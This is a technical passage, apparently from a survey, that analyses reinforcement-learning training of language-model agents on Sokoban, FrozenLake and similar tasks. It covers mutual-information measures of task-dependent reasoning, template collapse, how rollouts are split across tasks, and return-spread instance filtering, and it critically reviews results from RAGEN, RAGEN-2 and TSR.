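### Reasoning that depends on the task

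An agent can also see many tasks and produce varied text on each one without paying attention to which task it has. Input dependence is how far its reasoning changes with the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up to *RAGEN*, separate it from within-task diversity with a standard identity from information theory:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Here X is the input, meaning everything the agent can see when it starts to reason, and Z is the reasoning it writes, excluding the action that follows. H(Z) is the total variety of reasoning across all inputs. H(Z | X) is the conditional entropy, the average variety that remains for a given input. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(X; Z), which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Total variety is therefore the variety between tasks plus the variety within them.

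Suppose an agent sees one of two equally likely Sokoban boards, A and B, and has four possible pieces of reasoning, numbered 1 to 4. It writes 1 or 2 on board A and 3 or 4 on board B, with equal probability. Over both boards, each piece appears a quarter of the time, so the total entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On a given board only two pieces are possible, so the entropy within a board is 1 bit. The other bit is the mutual information between the board and the reasoning, since anyone who reads the reasoning can tell which board it came from.

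Now suppose the agent writes any of the four pieces with equal probability on either board. The total is still 2 bits, but all of the variety is now within each task, and you can't tell from the reasoning which board the agent saw. The table adds two more cases and lists *RAGEN-2*'s names for the four regimes.

| Regime | Reasoning on board A | Reasoning on board B | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
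|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Template collapse | any of the four | any of the four | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compressed reasoning | always 1 | always 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low-entropy collapse | always 1 | always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional entropy is highest under template collapse, so a researcher who watches only entropy would think that run the healthiest. Entropy also can't distinguish compressed reasoning from low-entropy collapse, because it is zero in both. Compressed reasoning, with one good line of thought for each board, may be what a finished agent needs. But it can be a problem during training, because identical attempts at a predictable puzzle give GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

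With P equally likely tasks, mutual information cannot exceed log₂ P bits, so it is zero in a batch with a single task, however closely the agent reads that task. Measuring input dependence therefore requires more than one task, but having many tasks doesn't ensure that the agent responds differently to them.

### Matching reasoning to its task

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long passages of reasoning, because there are too many possible texts. *RAGEN-2* estimates it by cross-scoring, which needs no second model. The trainer uses the model to calculate how probable each piece of reasoning in a batch is given each task in the batch. With 8 tasks and 16 pieces of reasoning per task, this produces 128 × 8 = 1,024 scores.

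If a piece of reasoning depends on its task, it should be more probable given that task than given any other. Retrieval accuracy is the share of pieces for which this is true. When the reasoning doesn't depend on the task at all, accuracy falls to chance, which is 12.5% with 8 tasks and 1.6% with 64.

A finer estimate takes into account how much better the reasoning fits its own task. For one piece of reasoning Z with |Z| tokens, the estimate is

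$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\Big[\log p(Z\mid X_{\text{own}})-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(Z\mid X_j)\Big]$$

and the trainer averages this over the batch. Suppose a ten-token piece has a log-probability of −12 after its own task and −20 after the only other task. The log of its average probability over both tasks is −12.69, so the difference is 0.69, or 0.069 per token. In natural logarithms, 0.69 equals 1 bit, the maximum for two tasks. A generic sentence with a log-probability of −15 after either task has a difference of zero.

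Wang and colleagues call these measures proxies, because the results depend on the sampled tasks and the scoring model. They can also overstate how much the agent uses the input. If an agent begins by copying out the board, its text is easy to match to its task, even if it then ignores the copy. On later turns, the input includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, so a repeated phrase could help identify the rollout without revealing anything about the puzzle. Some versions of the measure avoid the second problem by using only the first turn.

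### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call the Echo Trap, in which the agent improves at first, then settles on phrases that have earned rewards and repeats them until its performance declines. On the bandit task, the agent's early responses contained varied guesses about what the names Dragon and Phoenix might imply about the payouts. By step 150 its responses were nearly identical, and it chose Dragon without giving a reason.

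Dragon is the better arm, so the repeated answer was correct. But an agent that always responds the same way stops producing the alternatives it would need to correct itself. The Echo Trap is primarily a loss of within-task diversity. The bandit example can't show whether input dependence also fell, because every instance poses essentially the same choice.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that appear before performance drops. With PPO on FrozenLake, return spread fell sharply at step 40, which gave a clear warning because the average reward held up until step 90. On the bandit, return spread reached its lowest point around step 70, when the reward was still rising toward its peak at step 120. On Sokoban, return spread gave no warning because it fell together with the reward near step 10.

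Spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of the update, came later, around step 90 on FrozenLake, 110 on Sokoban and 170 on the bandit. After a spike, even a small update could drastically change the model's behaviour, and recovery was unlikely.

Entropy was harder to interpret. It declined steadily when training went well, as with GRPO on FrozenLake, but rose quickly or changed erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed on the bandit and Sokoban. A decline in entropy can therefore be a normal part of learning.

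### Template collapse

Template collapse is harder to notice because the text still looks varied. A Sokoban agent might write "I should line up with the box before pushing" on one attempt and "A careful route will keep the box free" on the next. Both are sensible but would fit almost any board. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found that retrieval accuracy dropped before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. They attribute the collapse to tasks whose returns vary little, where other terms in the training objective outweigh the reward.

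Even a partial collapse reduces mutual information. They prove that if a fraction α of the agent's reasoning comes from a template that is the same for every task, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α of its former value. In the example with two boards, suppose the agent reasons about the board half the time and otherwise picks one of the four pieces at random. Mutual information then falls from 1 bit to about 0.19, well below the upper limit of 0.5, while conditional entropy rises from 1 bit to about 1.81.

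The same arithmetic casts doubt on a common remedy for repetitive output, the entropy bonus, which is a term in the training objective that favours less predictable text. The identity implies that

$$\Delta I(X;Z)=\Delta H(Z)-\Delta H(Z\mid X)$$

An entropy bonus that adds variety within each task, without making tasks easier to tell apart, lowers the mutual information. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible, but their experiments are inconclusive. Changing the strength of the bonus affected entropy more than mutual information and rarely produced clearly better agents. In another comparison, mutual information stayed stable with an entropy bonus but dropped sharply in the baseline without task filtering.

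Simpler checks, such as format compliance and reasoning length, work less well. Some runs followed the required output format almost perfectly while their reasoning had low mutual information with the task. Wang and colleagues also treat shorter reasoning as a sign of template collapse, but length fell in all eight training runs they plotted, including a Sokoban run with the task filter that is supposed to prevent the collapse. When Djuhera and colleagues trained the 3B model on Sokoban with beam search, its average response also shrank, from 272 tokens to 152, while its success rate more than tripled.

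### How well mutual information predicts success

Wang and colleagues compared the measures with task success across runs with different entropy bonuses, penalties for moving away from the original model, and levels of task-filter strictness. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when runs with higher values of a measure always have higher success rates, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was +0.39 for the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

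Mutual information was the better predictor, but its correlation of 0.39 is modest. Squaring it suggests that the two rankings share only about 15% of their variation. The entropy correlations are close to zero, so entropy is uninformative in these runs. Wang and colleagues say that entropy points in the wrong direction, but correlations this small are weak evidence for that.

The choice of runs may also have contributed to the positive correlation. Stricter filtering raised both mutual information and success, while the other two interventions mainly changed entropy. Filtering could therefore produce a positive correlation even if input dependence contributed little to the agent's success.

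In individual Sokoban runs, retrieval accuracy was only loosely related to success. Without filtering, the agent reached a success rate of 17%, with a retrieval accuracy of 54% at that point. When the trainer selected tasks by response length, retrieval accuracy was 91%, but success peaked at only 16% and training later collapsed. Under one of the filters based on return spread, success reached 45%, the highest in the comparison, with a retrieval accuracy of 36%. Retrieval accuracy helps detect generic reasoning, but a high value doesn't mean the reasoning is good.

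### What TSR's entropy curves measure

Djuhera and colleagues use "exploration" in more than one of these senses. They explain stalled training by describing an agent that keeps repeating one successful trajectory from the same state, which is a lack of within-task diversity. When they introduce instance filtering, they use "exploration" to mean variety across tasks. To measure exploration, they plot rollout entropy during training for the 3B model on Sokoban.

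With all three search methods, entropy declined much as it did with filtering alone. Djuhera and colleagues take this as a sign that search doesn't disturb the balance between exploration and exploitation. This is reasonable for within-task diversity, at least in this one environment, but the curves don't measure variety across tasks. A trainer could replace the sixteen layouts in a batch with a single layout and get the same entropy if the model was equally uncertain about each token. The curves also can't rule out template collapse, because entropy stays high when it happens.

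Even for variety within a task, the evidence is incomplete. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is as it writes, not how much the selected rollouts differ from each other. Sixteen copies of one rollout have the same average token entropy as the original. This matters for beam search because the two rollouts from a tree can share their opening turns. Counting the distinct action sequences in each group would show directly whether the search had made the training data more repetitive.

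The test results provide some indirect evidence of input dependence. The agent trained with beam search solved about half of 256 held-out Sokoban puzzles. No fixed routine is likely to solve that many different layouts, so the agent's actions must depend on the board. Its written reasoning may still be generic, since an agent can write a sentence that fits any puzzle and then choose the right move. Cross-scoring could test the reasoning, but measuring task-level diversity would require a record of which layouts contributed to each update.

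## Why better attempts do not guarantee diversity across tasks

Search gives the agent better attempts to learn from, but a different part of the training loop decides which tasks those attempts belong to. Djuhera and colleagues say so in a single sentence, as their reason for adding a task filter, and do not spell out the argument. It rests on three premises:

1. An update averages terms, one for each sampled task.
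2. Search changes which rollouts go into each term.
3. Task-level diversity depends on which tasks the trainer samples and how much weight each one gets.

It follows that higher rollout quality leaves task-level diversity undetermined. In symbols, the update is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}w_i\,g(u_i)$$

where $g(u_i)$ is the direction in which the rollouts for task $u_i$ push the policy and $w_i$ is the task's weight. A filter sets some weights to zero. Under GRPO with returns of 0 or 1, the return spread also acts as a weight. In TSR the trainer draws all 16 tasks before the search begins on any of them, so the search cannot influence the draw.

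The first premise holds exactly for GRPO, which treats each group separately. PPO's critic learns from all the tasks, so rollouts on one task can affect the advantages on another, but the update is still a sum over tasks. The other two premises are not fully separate, because a task's weight can depend on its rollouts. Search can therefore change task-level diversity, and the argument shows only that search does not necessarily increase it.

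### Two batches with the same success rate

Suppose an agent solves each Sokoban layout in a set 25% of the time, and search doubles that to 50%. A trainer could fill a batch with 16 groups of 16 rollouts, using either the same layout for every group or a different layout for each. In both cases, search raises the expected number of successes from 64 to 128 out of 256, so rollout quality improves by the same amount whether the batch contains one task or sixteen.

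Rollout quality can also fall while the set of sampled tasks stays the same, as it would if the second trainer switched off the search but kept the same sixteen layouts. TSR's experiments come close to this case. On FrozenLake, runs with and without beam search both sampled 16 tasks per step, yet the success rates of the resulting agents differed by 12 points.

The two batches can produce very different agents. In the small warehouse described earlier, the moves up, right, down, right, up solve the puzzle. An agent that trains only on that layout can earn a perfect return by always playing those five moves, whatever board it sees. On sixteen different layouts, this habit would fail most of the time, so the update would discourage it.

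Repeating a task also makes the update noisier. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) shows that the variance of the gradient has the same form as the variance of the average return given earlier. The part due to differences between tasks is therefore sixteen times larger when all 256 rollouts are on one layout than when they cover sixteen layouts. Search changes the rollouts, so it can change how much the gradient varies within and between tasks, but it does not change the number of tasks.

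The formula assumes independent rollouts and a baseline that doesn't depend on them. GRPO's group mean depends on the rollouts, and paired rollouts from a beam search aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide for TSR. Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter model, comparing one rollout per task with eight rollouts per task on an eighth as many tasks. Eight per task consistently gave higher gradient variance, and the gap was wider for a mixture of subjects than for mathematics alone. They computed each task's baseline from eight extra rollouts made in advance, which isolates the effect of the number of tasks but leaves those extra rollouts out of the budget.

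### Search can revive a hopeless task

One objection is that better attempts can bring new tasks into the update. Under GRPO, a task that the agent always fails contributes nothing, because every attempt gets the same reward. If search finds one success, the rewards in the group differ and the task starts to contribute.

The effect can be large. Suppose a batch has 16 tasks, each of which the agent solves 1% of the time, with returns of 0 or 1. A group of 16 independent attempts at one task contains a success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so on average only two or three tasks contribute to the update. If search raises the success rate to 10%, the probability becomes 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and about 13 tasks contribute. The update then draws on about five times as many tasks, even though the task sampler hasn't changed.

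Cheng and colleagues observed something similar without search when they ran more rollouts per problem in single-turn mathematics. They counted a problem as hard if a reference model solved it at most once in sixteen rollouts. On hard problems, more rollouts turned up rare successes and widened the range of problems that the trained model could solve at least occasionally. On easier problems, extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent.

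Getting this effect through extra sampling takes a lot of compute, however. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) discusses BroRL, which raises the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512 so that fewer groups are unanimous. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 512 contains a success 99.4% of the time. But the same 512 rollouts could cover 32 tasks with 16 attempts each, and about five of those tasks would contribute. For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups increase the share of tasks that contribute but reduce the number of contributing tasks. Search avoids this trade-off if it makes each attempt more likely to succeed with little extra compute. If it raised the success rate to 10%, about 26 of the 32 tasks would contribute.

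The objection is right that search can bring more tasks into an update, possibly many more under favourable conditions. But search can't add a task that the trainer didn't sample, and it can't make a sampled task contribute if the policy never proposes the necessary move, because every candidate action comes from the policy. Search can also remove tasks. For example, when best-of-N discards every failure on an easy task, the remaining rollouts all have the same outcome and the task no longer contributes. Whether the number of contributing tasks rises or falls depends on how hard the sampled tasks are for the current agent.

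Branching in *TRACE* (2026) did not spread the update over a larger share of tasks. This method for training agents first samples complete rollouts, then uses the rest of its budget to sample new continuations from points within them. In question answering that requires several searches, it had a budget of about 2,048 rollouts, the same as a baseline with eight rollouts on each of 256 tasks. The share of active tasks was no higher than in the baselines, so the method gained no advantage from seeing more distinct tasks. Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that search changes the spread of returns, and therefore which tasks their filter keeps, but they did not measure this effect separately.

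### Skills that transfer

Another objection is that practice on one task may help with others. An agent that learns from one Sokoban layout not to push boxes into corners has learned something useful on every layout. If most skills transfer this way, excellent attempts at a few tasks could substitute for training on a wider variety of tasks.

There is some sign of transfer between games. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Sokoban and tested them on FrozenLake, where the best reached 21.5%. Djuhera and colleagues measured 6.4% on FrozenLake for an untrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, the size that *RAGEN* used for most of its puzzle experiments. The two papers used somewhat different set-ups, so this comparison is only weak evidence of transfer. Part of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format, which helps in any game.

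Learning on some problems can also interfere with learning on others. Cheng and colleagues describe this interference and find that more rollouts per problem reduce it. This is a reason to prefer larger groups of rollouts, even when that means fewer tasks in the batch. A wide range of tasks may not help if each one gets too few attempts to produce a reliable update.

Transfer affects how much diversity an agent needs, but not how much a batch has. If an agent could learn everything worth knowing about Sokoban from one layout, the trainer in the example could safely use that layout sixteen times, but the batch would still contain one task. Better attempts therefore still don't guarantee diversity across tasks, though this matters less in domains where skills transfer easily.

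### A broad pool already supplies variety

The batch with one repeated layout is artificial. Sixteen random draws from the 12,087 requests in the original WebShop are all different about 99% of the time, and a program that generates Sokoban layouts can produce a practically endless supply. Sampling uniformly from a broad pool is enough to get many different tasks, with or without search.

This is a good practical point, and it probably describes TSR's experiments. It is also consistent with the argument, because the variety comes from the pool and the sampler, and search would not have added that variety if the pool had been narrow.

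Uniform sampling also has limits. It gives each instance the same chance, so a common kind of task will dominate. If 90% of the layouts in a pool are easy and 10% are hard, a batch of sixteen will contain no hard layouts about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). A task that enters the batch also may not contribute to the update. Once the agent has mastered the easy layouts, the attempts in most groups will all get the same reward, so the few hard layouts in a typical batch will supply nearly all the signal, even though the batch still has sixteen tasks.

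### Splitting a fixed budget in RAGEN

Even if diversity across tasks needs separate attention, it might not help much. The most direct evidence on this question comes from experiments that keep the number of rollouts constant and vary how many tasks share them. The table gives the full results of the *RAGEN* experiment with a fixed batch size. Wang and colleagues trained only on ordinary Sokoban, so the last two columns measure transfer.

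| Rollouts per task | Sokoban (%) | Sokoban, new vocabulary (%) | FrozenLake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 12.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more tasks per batch improve generalisation, provided that each task has several rollouts to compare. But each score comes from only 256 test tasks, and its standard error is

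$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{256}}=0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points at a success rate of 20%. For the difference between two such scores it is √2 times larger, about 3.5 points. By the usual standard of roughly two standard errors, a difference has to reach about 7 points before chance in the choice of test tasks becomes an unlikely explanation.

The ordinary Sokoban scores differ by at most 1.6 points, so they show no effect. On the new vocabulary, the largest gap is 5.9 points, between four and eight rollouts per task, which is also below the threshold. The true threshold may be somewhat lower because all the agents faced the same test tasks. In the paired FrozenLake results that Djuhera and colleagues published, sharing the tasks reduces the standard error of the difference by about an eighth. A similar reduction here would lower the threshold to about 6 points,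 still slightly above the new-vocabulary gap.

On FrozenLake, 4 rollouts per task beat 1 or 2 by 9 points, which clearly exceeds the threshold. Using 16 beat them by 7 points, which barely exceeds it because the error is a little smaller at lower success rates. The gaps for 8 and 32 do not exceed the threshold on their own, but all four larger group sizes did better than both smaller ones. The average success rate was 19.0% for the larger sizes and 12.5% for the smaller ones.

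Only the harm from having too few rollouts per task therefore stands out from the noise. Going from 32 rollouts per task to four increases diversity by allowing eight times as many tasks. Scores were 5.2 points higher on the new vocabulary and 3.5 points higher on FrozenLake with four rollouts. Wang and colleagues expected improvements, but either gain could be due to chance.

Other choices had far larger effects in the same environments. When Wang and colleagues let the agent take up to six actions per turn instead of one, its success rate on ordinary Sokoban rose from 12.1% to 33.6%.

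### A second test in RAGEN-2

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, dividing 128 rollouts among tasks in four ways. They repeated three of these divisions with a filter that drops tasks whose rollouts earn similar returns. The fourth had only one rollout per task, so there was no spread in returns to measure.

| Tasks × rollouts per task | Without filtering (%) | With filtering (%) |
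|---|---|---|
| 8 × 16 | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8 | 27.3 |
| 128 × 1 | 23.6 | – |

This test used 512 tasks, which lowers the threshold to about 5 points. Without filtering, moving from 8 tasks to 32 added 8.6 points, and moving from 8 to 128 added 8.0. Both gains would pass even the 7-point threshold for 256 tasks. They are better evidence for task-level diversity than anything in the earlier experiment, and they come from ordinary Sokoban, where that experiment found none.

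The pattern is not steady, though. Training with 64 tasks scored 5.4 points lower than training with 32, slightly more than the threshold, and there is no obvious reason why 64 should be worse than both 32 and 128. The cause may be variation between training runs, which the sampling error doesn't include. *RAGEN-2* reports unfiltered results of 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% in different experiments with what appear to be the same model, game and split of 8 tasks by 16 rollouts. Each score is also the highest that the agent reached during training, which favours runs with a lucky peak.

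With filtering, scores range from 23.6% to 27.4%, and the differences are within sampling error. The 8-task split gained 8 points from the filter, as much as it would have gained from using 128 tasks. One explanation is that uninformative tasks harm training on a small batch more than lack of variety does, though a single run per setting can't establish that.

### Why one rollout per task is rarely best

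In experiments on mathematics, eight rollouts per task worked better than one, although the variance formula alone favours a single rollout per task. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three models on two sets of problems, keeping the number of tasks times the number of rollouts per task at 256. In all six combinations of model and problem set, 32 tasks with eight rollouts each gave higher test accuracy than 256 tasks with one. The gain ranged from 1 point for an OLMo model on the harder problems to 16 points (from 40% to 56%) for a Qwen model on the easier ones.

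The disagreement arises because the formula assumes a good baseline, while GRPO has to estimate one from the group. A method that gets its baseline another way can use smaller groups. Choi and colleagues built such a method, which predicts the expected reward from the model's internal states and needs only two rollouts per task. Given equal compute on problems from six domains, it did better than DAPO with eight rollouts per task.

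The best number of rollouts per prompt also depends on how much compute it takes to process a new prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* argues for more prompts on the assumption that all rollouts take the same compute. In practice, the model has to process each new prompt once and can reuse that work for further rollouts. When the analysis includes this compute, the best number of rollouts per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio of the compute for reading a prompt to the compute for writing a response. If that ratio becomes eight times as large, the best number of rollouts per prompt becomes four times as large. An agent with long instructions and short replies should therefore use more rollouts per prompt than one with short instructions and long replies.

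Cheng and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, using about 120,000 hours of high-end GPU time. They varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024 problems and the group size from 8 to 2,048 rollouts per problem. Within a moderate range, batch size had little effect on the final model, while group size mattered more. With 32 problems per batch, the best group size on the easier set grew with the total budget before levelling off at around 512.

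That result concerns the variety within each update, and a run consists of many updates, so task-level diversity may still matter over the whole run. With 32 problems per batch, a trainer can work through the 6,000 easier problems in that study in 188 updates. The TSR runs on Sokoban sampled 16 layouts at each of up to 200 steps, for up to 3,200 draws in total. Small batches can still cover a broad pool over time, so an agent may tolerate little variety in each update as long as the tasks keep changing between updates.

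## Choosing which task instances to learn from

Random sampling from a broad pool puts many different tasks in a batch, but the agent learns nothing from tasks where every attempt earns the same return. Instance filtering drops these tasks before the update. Wang and colleagues proposed the filter for language agents in *RAGEN*, and Djuhera and colleagues added it to TSR to promote variety across tasks. Because the filter can only remove tasks from a batch, any variety it adds is indirect.

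### How the filter works

In TSR, the trainer samples 16 task instances and generates 16 rollouts for each. It then calculates each task's return spread,

$$U(u)=\operatorname{Std}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u)}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

ranks the tasks by U, and keeps the top quarter. PPO or GRPO updates the policy on the 64 rollouts from those four tasks and ignores the other 192. The next step starts with 16 new tasks. *RAGEN* also keeps a quarter by default but samples only eight tasks per step, so each update uses two.

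Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at each of eight FrozenLake maps and succeeds 0, 0, 1, 4, 8, 11, 14 and 16 times. Keeping the quarter of maps with the largest spread leaves those with 8 and 11 successes, which have spreads of 0.5 and 0.46. Three of the discarded maps had unanimous results, so their rewards would have given GRPO no training signal. The other three, with 1, 4 and 14 successes, would have given it some.

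The idea comes from active learning, in which a learner picks the examples it is least certain about and asks for their labels. Wang and colleagues treat varied returns as a sign that the outcome is uncertain, which rules out tasks that are trivial for the agent or far too hard. Active learning saves labels by choosing examples before they are labeled, but the instance filter chooses tasks after the agent has made all its attempts, so it saves only the compute for the update. Wang and colleagues found in *RAGEN-2* that a similar filter shortened training steps by 26% to 41%.

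### Why success rates near one half rank highest

If the return R is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then R² equals R, and both have an average of p. The variance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\mathbb{E}[R]^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The derivative of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 1/2, where the spread reaches its maximum of 0.5. The spread is 0.43 at success rates of 25% and 75%, 0.3 at 10% and 90%, and 0.1 at 1% and 99%.

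The curve is flat near its peak, so the filter is much better at separating tasks with mixed results from tasks whose attempts all succeed or all fail than at distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 50% one. Chance also makes the ranking less reliable. A task with a true success rate of 50% yields between 5 and 11 successes in 92% of groups of 16 attempts, and the measured spread in those groups ranges from 0.46 to 0.5.

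Sokoban follows the same pattern on a larger scale. If a success returns about 10.5 and a failure about −0.5, the spread is 11√(p(1−p)), with a maximum of 5.5.

### Delayed collapse in RAGEN

Wang and colleagues tested the filter as a remedy for the Echo Trap, the collapse into repeated phrases. When they trained an agent with PPO on FrozenLake without the filter, it collapsed after about 100 steps. Keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. The filter helped only modestly with GRPO. They chose to keep 25% by default, but warned that such a strict filter may not suit every environment.

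Filtering may have delayed collapse partly by reducing the number of updates per step. Wang and colleagues updated the model on 32 rollouts at a time, so the 128 rollouts in an unfiltered step gave four updates. If each update still used 32 rollouts after filtering, keeping 75% of the rollouts would give three updates per step. The unfiltered agent would have collapsed after about 400 updates and the filtered one after about 420. With half the tasks, the agent would reach 400 updates only at step 200, when training stopped. Comparing the runs by number of updates would show whether the choice of tasks made a difference.

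The gain was smaller on WebShop, where returns already varied widely within most groups, so the filter had fewer uninformative tasks to remove. The full method in *RAGEN* also dropped the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, and loosened the clipping, so we can't attribute its overall advantage over the baseline to the filter alone.

### Weak signal and constant noise

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues explain why tasks with little spread might do harm as well as waste compute. Each update combines a task gradient, which comes from differences in reward, with a regularization gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. For a task x, they show that

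$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\mid x\big]}$$

where s is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the task gradient is the average of the advantage times s, and the advantage has the same variance as the return. When the spread is small, so is the task gradient. Regularization doesn't depend on the reward, so it continues at full strength.

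Suppose regularization contributes a gradient of size 1 on every task, and the task gradient has size 9 on one task and 0.25 on another. Regularization then makes up 10% of the combined size on the first task and 80% on the second. Because regularization pushes the reasoning in much the same way on every task, repeated updates like the second could produce template collapse.

To check this, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into six equal groups by return variance and measured the gradients in each. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the regularization gradient stayed flat. This supports the first part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that regularization causes the collapse. Showing that would require testing whether the filter still helps with regularization switched off.

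The account also needs adjusting for GRPO, which divides every advantage by the return spread. Suppose all 16 attempts at a Sokoban puzzle fail, with 15 returning −0.5 and one returning −0.4 because it used one move fewer. The spread is only 0.024, but the shorter attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone success among 15 failures, so the update strongly reinforces a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues prove that this normalization can amplify noise as the variance shrinks, and they observed sizeable task gradients even where the variance was close to zero. A group with nearly identical returns can therefore contribute a large gradient in an almost arbitrary direction. Dropping the group removes that gradient as well as the regularization.

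### A share of the variance instead of a share of the tasks

A rule that always keeps a quarter of the tasks ignores how many of them are informative. SNR-Aware Filtering, the method in *RAGEN-2* (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio), keeps a share of the total variance instead. The trainer ranks the tasks by variance and adds them up from the top until the running total reaches a fraction ρ of the total:

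$$k^*=\min\Big\{k:\sum_{j=1}^{k}\operatorname{Var}_{(j)}\ge\rho\sum_{i=1}^{P}\operatorname{Var}_i\Big\}$$

Wang and colleagues call this top-p filtering and usually set ρ to 0.9. The variances of the eight FrozenLake maps add up to 0.82, so the variances of the selected maps must add up to at least 0.74. The maps with 8, 11 and 4 successes total 0.65, and adding the map with 14 brings the total to 0.76. The rule keeps those four maps and drops the one with a single success. If all eight maps had equal variances, it would keep all of them.

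The number of tasks therefore adapts to the batch. On Sokoban, the filter kept an average of 3.2 of eight tasks, and fewer as training went on because more groups became unanimous. Wang and colleagues say the filter can also reject an entire batch when most tasks carry little signal. The formula alone doesn't do this because it compares tasks only with each other, so it would keep the same tasks if every variance shrank a hundredfold. Rejecting a weak batch requires an extra condition, such as the optional exclusion of tasks with zero variance.

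### Gains and failures in RAGEN-2

Wang and colleagues compared training with and without the filter on Sokoban, FrozenLake, MetaMathQA mathematics problems and the arithmetic game Countdown. Their FrozenLake is much less slippery than the version described earlier: 98% of moves go as intended. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rates with and without the filter.

| Algorithm | Sokoban (%) | FrozenLake (%) | MetaMathQA (%) | Countdown (%) |
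|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |

Across all the algorithms, models and input types tested, the filter raised the success rate in 30 of 40 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in eight. Seven of the eight drops were 1.2 points or less, and the other was 3.0 points, for GRPO on FrozenLake. With 512 test tasks, a drop that size could easily be chance, though a separate experiment with larger batches also showed a drop, of 5.0 points.

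The 16-point gain for PPO on Sokoban is too large to be sampling error, but its size is uncertain. In three experiments with what appear to be the same settings, the filtered agent reached 23.6%, 28.9% and 38%, all above the best unfiltered result of 17%. The largest gains were on FrozenLake, where a vision-language model went from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with images. An ordinary language model of the same size reached 67% on FrozenLake without filtering, so these gains are probably due as much to failed baseline runs as to better learning.

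Wang and colleagues suggest predicting whether the filter will help by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' variances by their mean. A high ratio means that a few informative tasks stand out. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, and 0.33 for GRPO on FrozenLake, where it hurt. The logic is sound, since ranking tasks with similar variances gains little, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

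### Which tasks are worth keeping

In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues varied which tasks the trainer kept but not how many. They split each batch of eight Sokoban tasks into quarters by return spread and trained four agents, each on a different quarter.

| Quarter of tasks used | Range of spread | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Widest spread | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5 |
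| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7 |
| Narrowest spread | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0 |

The results fall into two pairs, not the steady decline from widest to narrowest spread that Wang and colleagues describe. The pairs probably reflect whether the attempts in a group had mixed or uniform outcomes. A Sokoban group has a spread of 4.4 or more when 20% to 80% of its attempts succeed, and 0.2 or less when all succeed or all fail and only the number of moves differs. The experiment therefore shows that an agent learns more from groups with mixed outcomes. Among those groups, training on the widest spread gave an advantage of only 1.6 points, well within sampling error, so there is little evidence that success rates near one half are better than other mixed rates.

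Results from other filters in *RAGEN-2* point the same way.

| Sokoban tasks kept at each step | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| The quarter with the widest spread | 22 |
| The half with the widest spread | 44 |
| The half with the narrowest spread | 29 |
| Enough to supply 50% of the variance | 29 |
| Enough to supply 90% of the variance | 38 |
| Those with at least 5% of the largest variance | 42 |
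| Those with at least 20% of the largest variance | 45 |

The rules that worked best were fairly lenient. In the FrozenLake example, both threshold rules would keep all five maps with mixed results and drop only those where every attempt had the same result. Keeping half the tasks did twice as well as keeping a quarter, the default share in *RAGEN* and TSR. It also did slightly better than the 90% rule, although Wang and colleagues found that top-p filtering worked better than a fixed share in their main comparison.

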